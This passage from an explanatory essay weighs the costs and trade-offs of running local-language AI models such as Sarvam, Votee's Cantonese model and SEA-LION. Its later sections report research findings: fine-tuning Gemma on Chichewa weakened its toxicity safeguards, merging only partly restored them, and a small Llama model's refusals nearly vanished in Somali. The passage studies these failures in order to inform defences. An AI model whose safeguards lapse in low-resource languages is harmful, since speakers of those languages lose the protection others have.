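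Sarvam's products also complicate the warning. On the day of the speech, the company opened Token Factory, which sells API access to its own and foreign models running on GPUs in India. The operators of a Hindi farm line that used it would still be renting access, but from an Indian company under Indian law. They could also download Sarvam's published weights if the terms got worse and they could afford the machines. That is more than OpenAI offers, but they still wouldn't decide how Sarvam trains its next model.

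Sarvam's best-documented advantage is its tokenizer, which has low tokenization premiums for Indian languages. A speech and a product launch are weak evidence of how well the answers from Sarvam's models compare with those of GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, or of how many people use Sarvam's models. Santali speakers would also want to know how well the model understands their language, which efficient tokenization doesn't establish.

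Ting, Votee's founder, told Gordon that the company trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Cantonese has about 80 million speakers to share that cost. For a language with 100,000 speakers, the same amount would come to $2.50 per speaker, not including the cost of running the model.

### Who supplies the safeguards

A team that runs its own model can decide what it refuses, but is also responsible for making those refusals work. In its description of SEA-LION v4.5, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. Singapore's government funds the model, but a two-person team that downloads it doesn't get safety staff to help with that training.

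Adapting a model can also remove safeguards it already had. Zamir and colleagues tested their models for toxicity in English before and after merging. On ToxiGen, where a higher score is better, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 81. The Chichewa expert trained from it scored 42, although the researchers had removed toxic material from its training text. Merging raised the score to 78. On another test, where a lower score is better, merging only partly reversed the damage. Gemma scored 0.35, the expert 4.79 and the merged model 1.44.

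All these tests were in English, so they don't show whether the merged model would refuse a harmful request in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages. The small Llama model's refusals nearly disappeared in Somali, which is a reason to take that warning seriously.

Some of the missing protection is affordable. A local test like the one Akinode and colleagues ran would cost a few hundred dollars, and a team can add an open-weight filter that follows a written policy. The filter also needs memory and computing power, which raises F, and somebody must keep reading the failures and correcting them. A cooperative that runs its own model can let it answer a question about pesticide doses that a provider's filter would have blocked, but the cooperative will have to find any mistake in the dose itself.
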